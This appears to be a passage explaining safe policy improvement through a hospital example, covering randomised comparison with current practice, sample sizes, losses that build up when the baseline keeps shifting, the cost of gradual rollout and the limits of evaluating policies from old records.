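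The hospital can avoid much of this problem by randomly assigning some patients to current practice during the same period, so that a change in the disease affects both groups. By the Hoeffding calculation, it needs about 300 patients in each group to detect a true difference between 80% and 70%, or 600 in all instead of 150. The result still holds only for the conditions during the trial.

Permitted losses can also add up. If the hospital accepts a policy up to 0.02 worse than the baseline, makes it the new baseline and repeats this ten times, it may lose 0.20 without breaking the rule. Keeping the original baseline as a fixed minimum prevents this.

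Starting with a small share of patients means fewer recoveries when the new policy is better. If only 5% of patients receive it, the hospital treats 3,000 patients before 150 have tried it. The other 2,850 receive current practice, and if the new policy succeeds with 80% of patients, about 285 fewer of them recover than if the hospital had switched immediately. Raising the share in stages reduces this loss. But if the new policy's true success rate is 72%, giving it to the required 3,745 patients at a 5% share means treating about 75,000 patients in total, which takes seven and a half years at a hospital that treats 10,000 a year.

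A policy that passes may still have a large optimality gap, because the comparison doesn't reveal the optimal value. Methods that use old records can make the gap harder to discover. If current practice never uses the treatment that would cure 80% of patients, the records contain no successes for it, so the lower limit on its cure rate is zero and the hospital has no evidence to support approving it.
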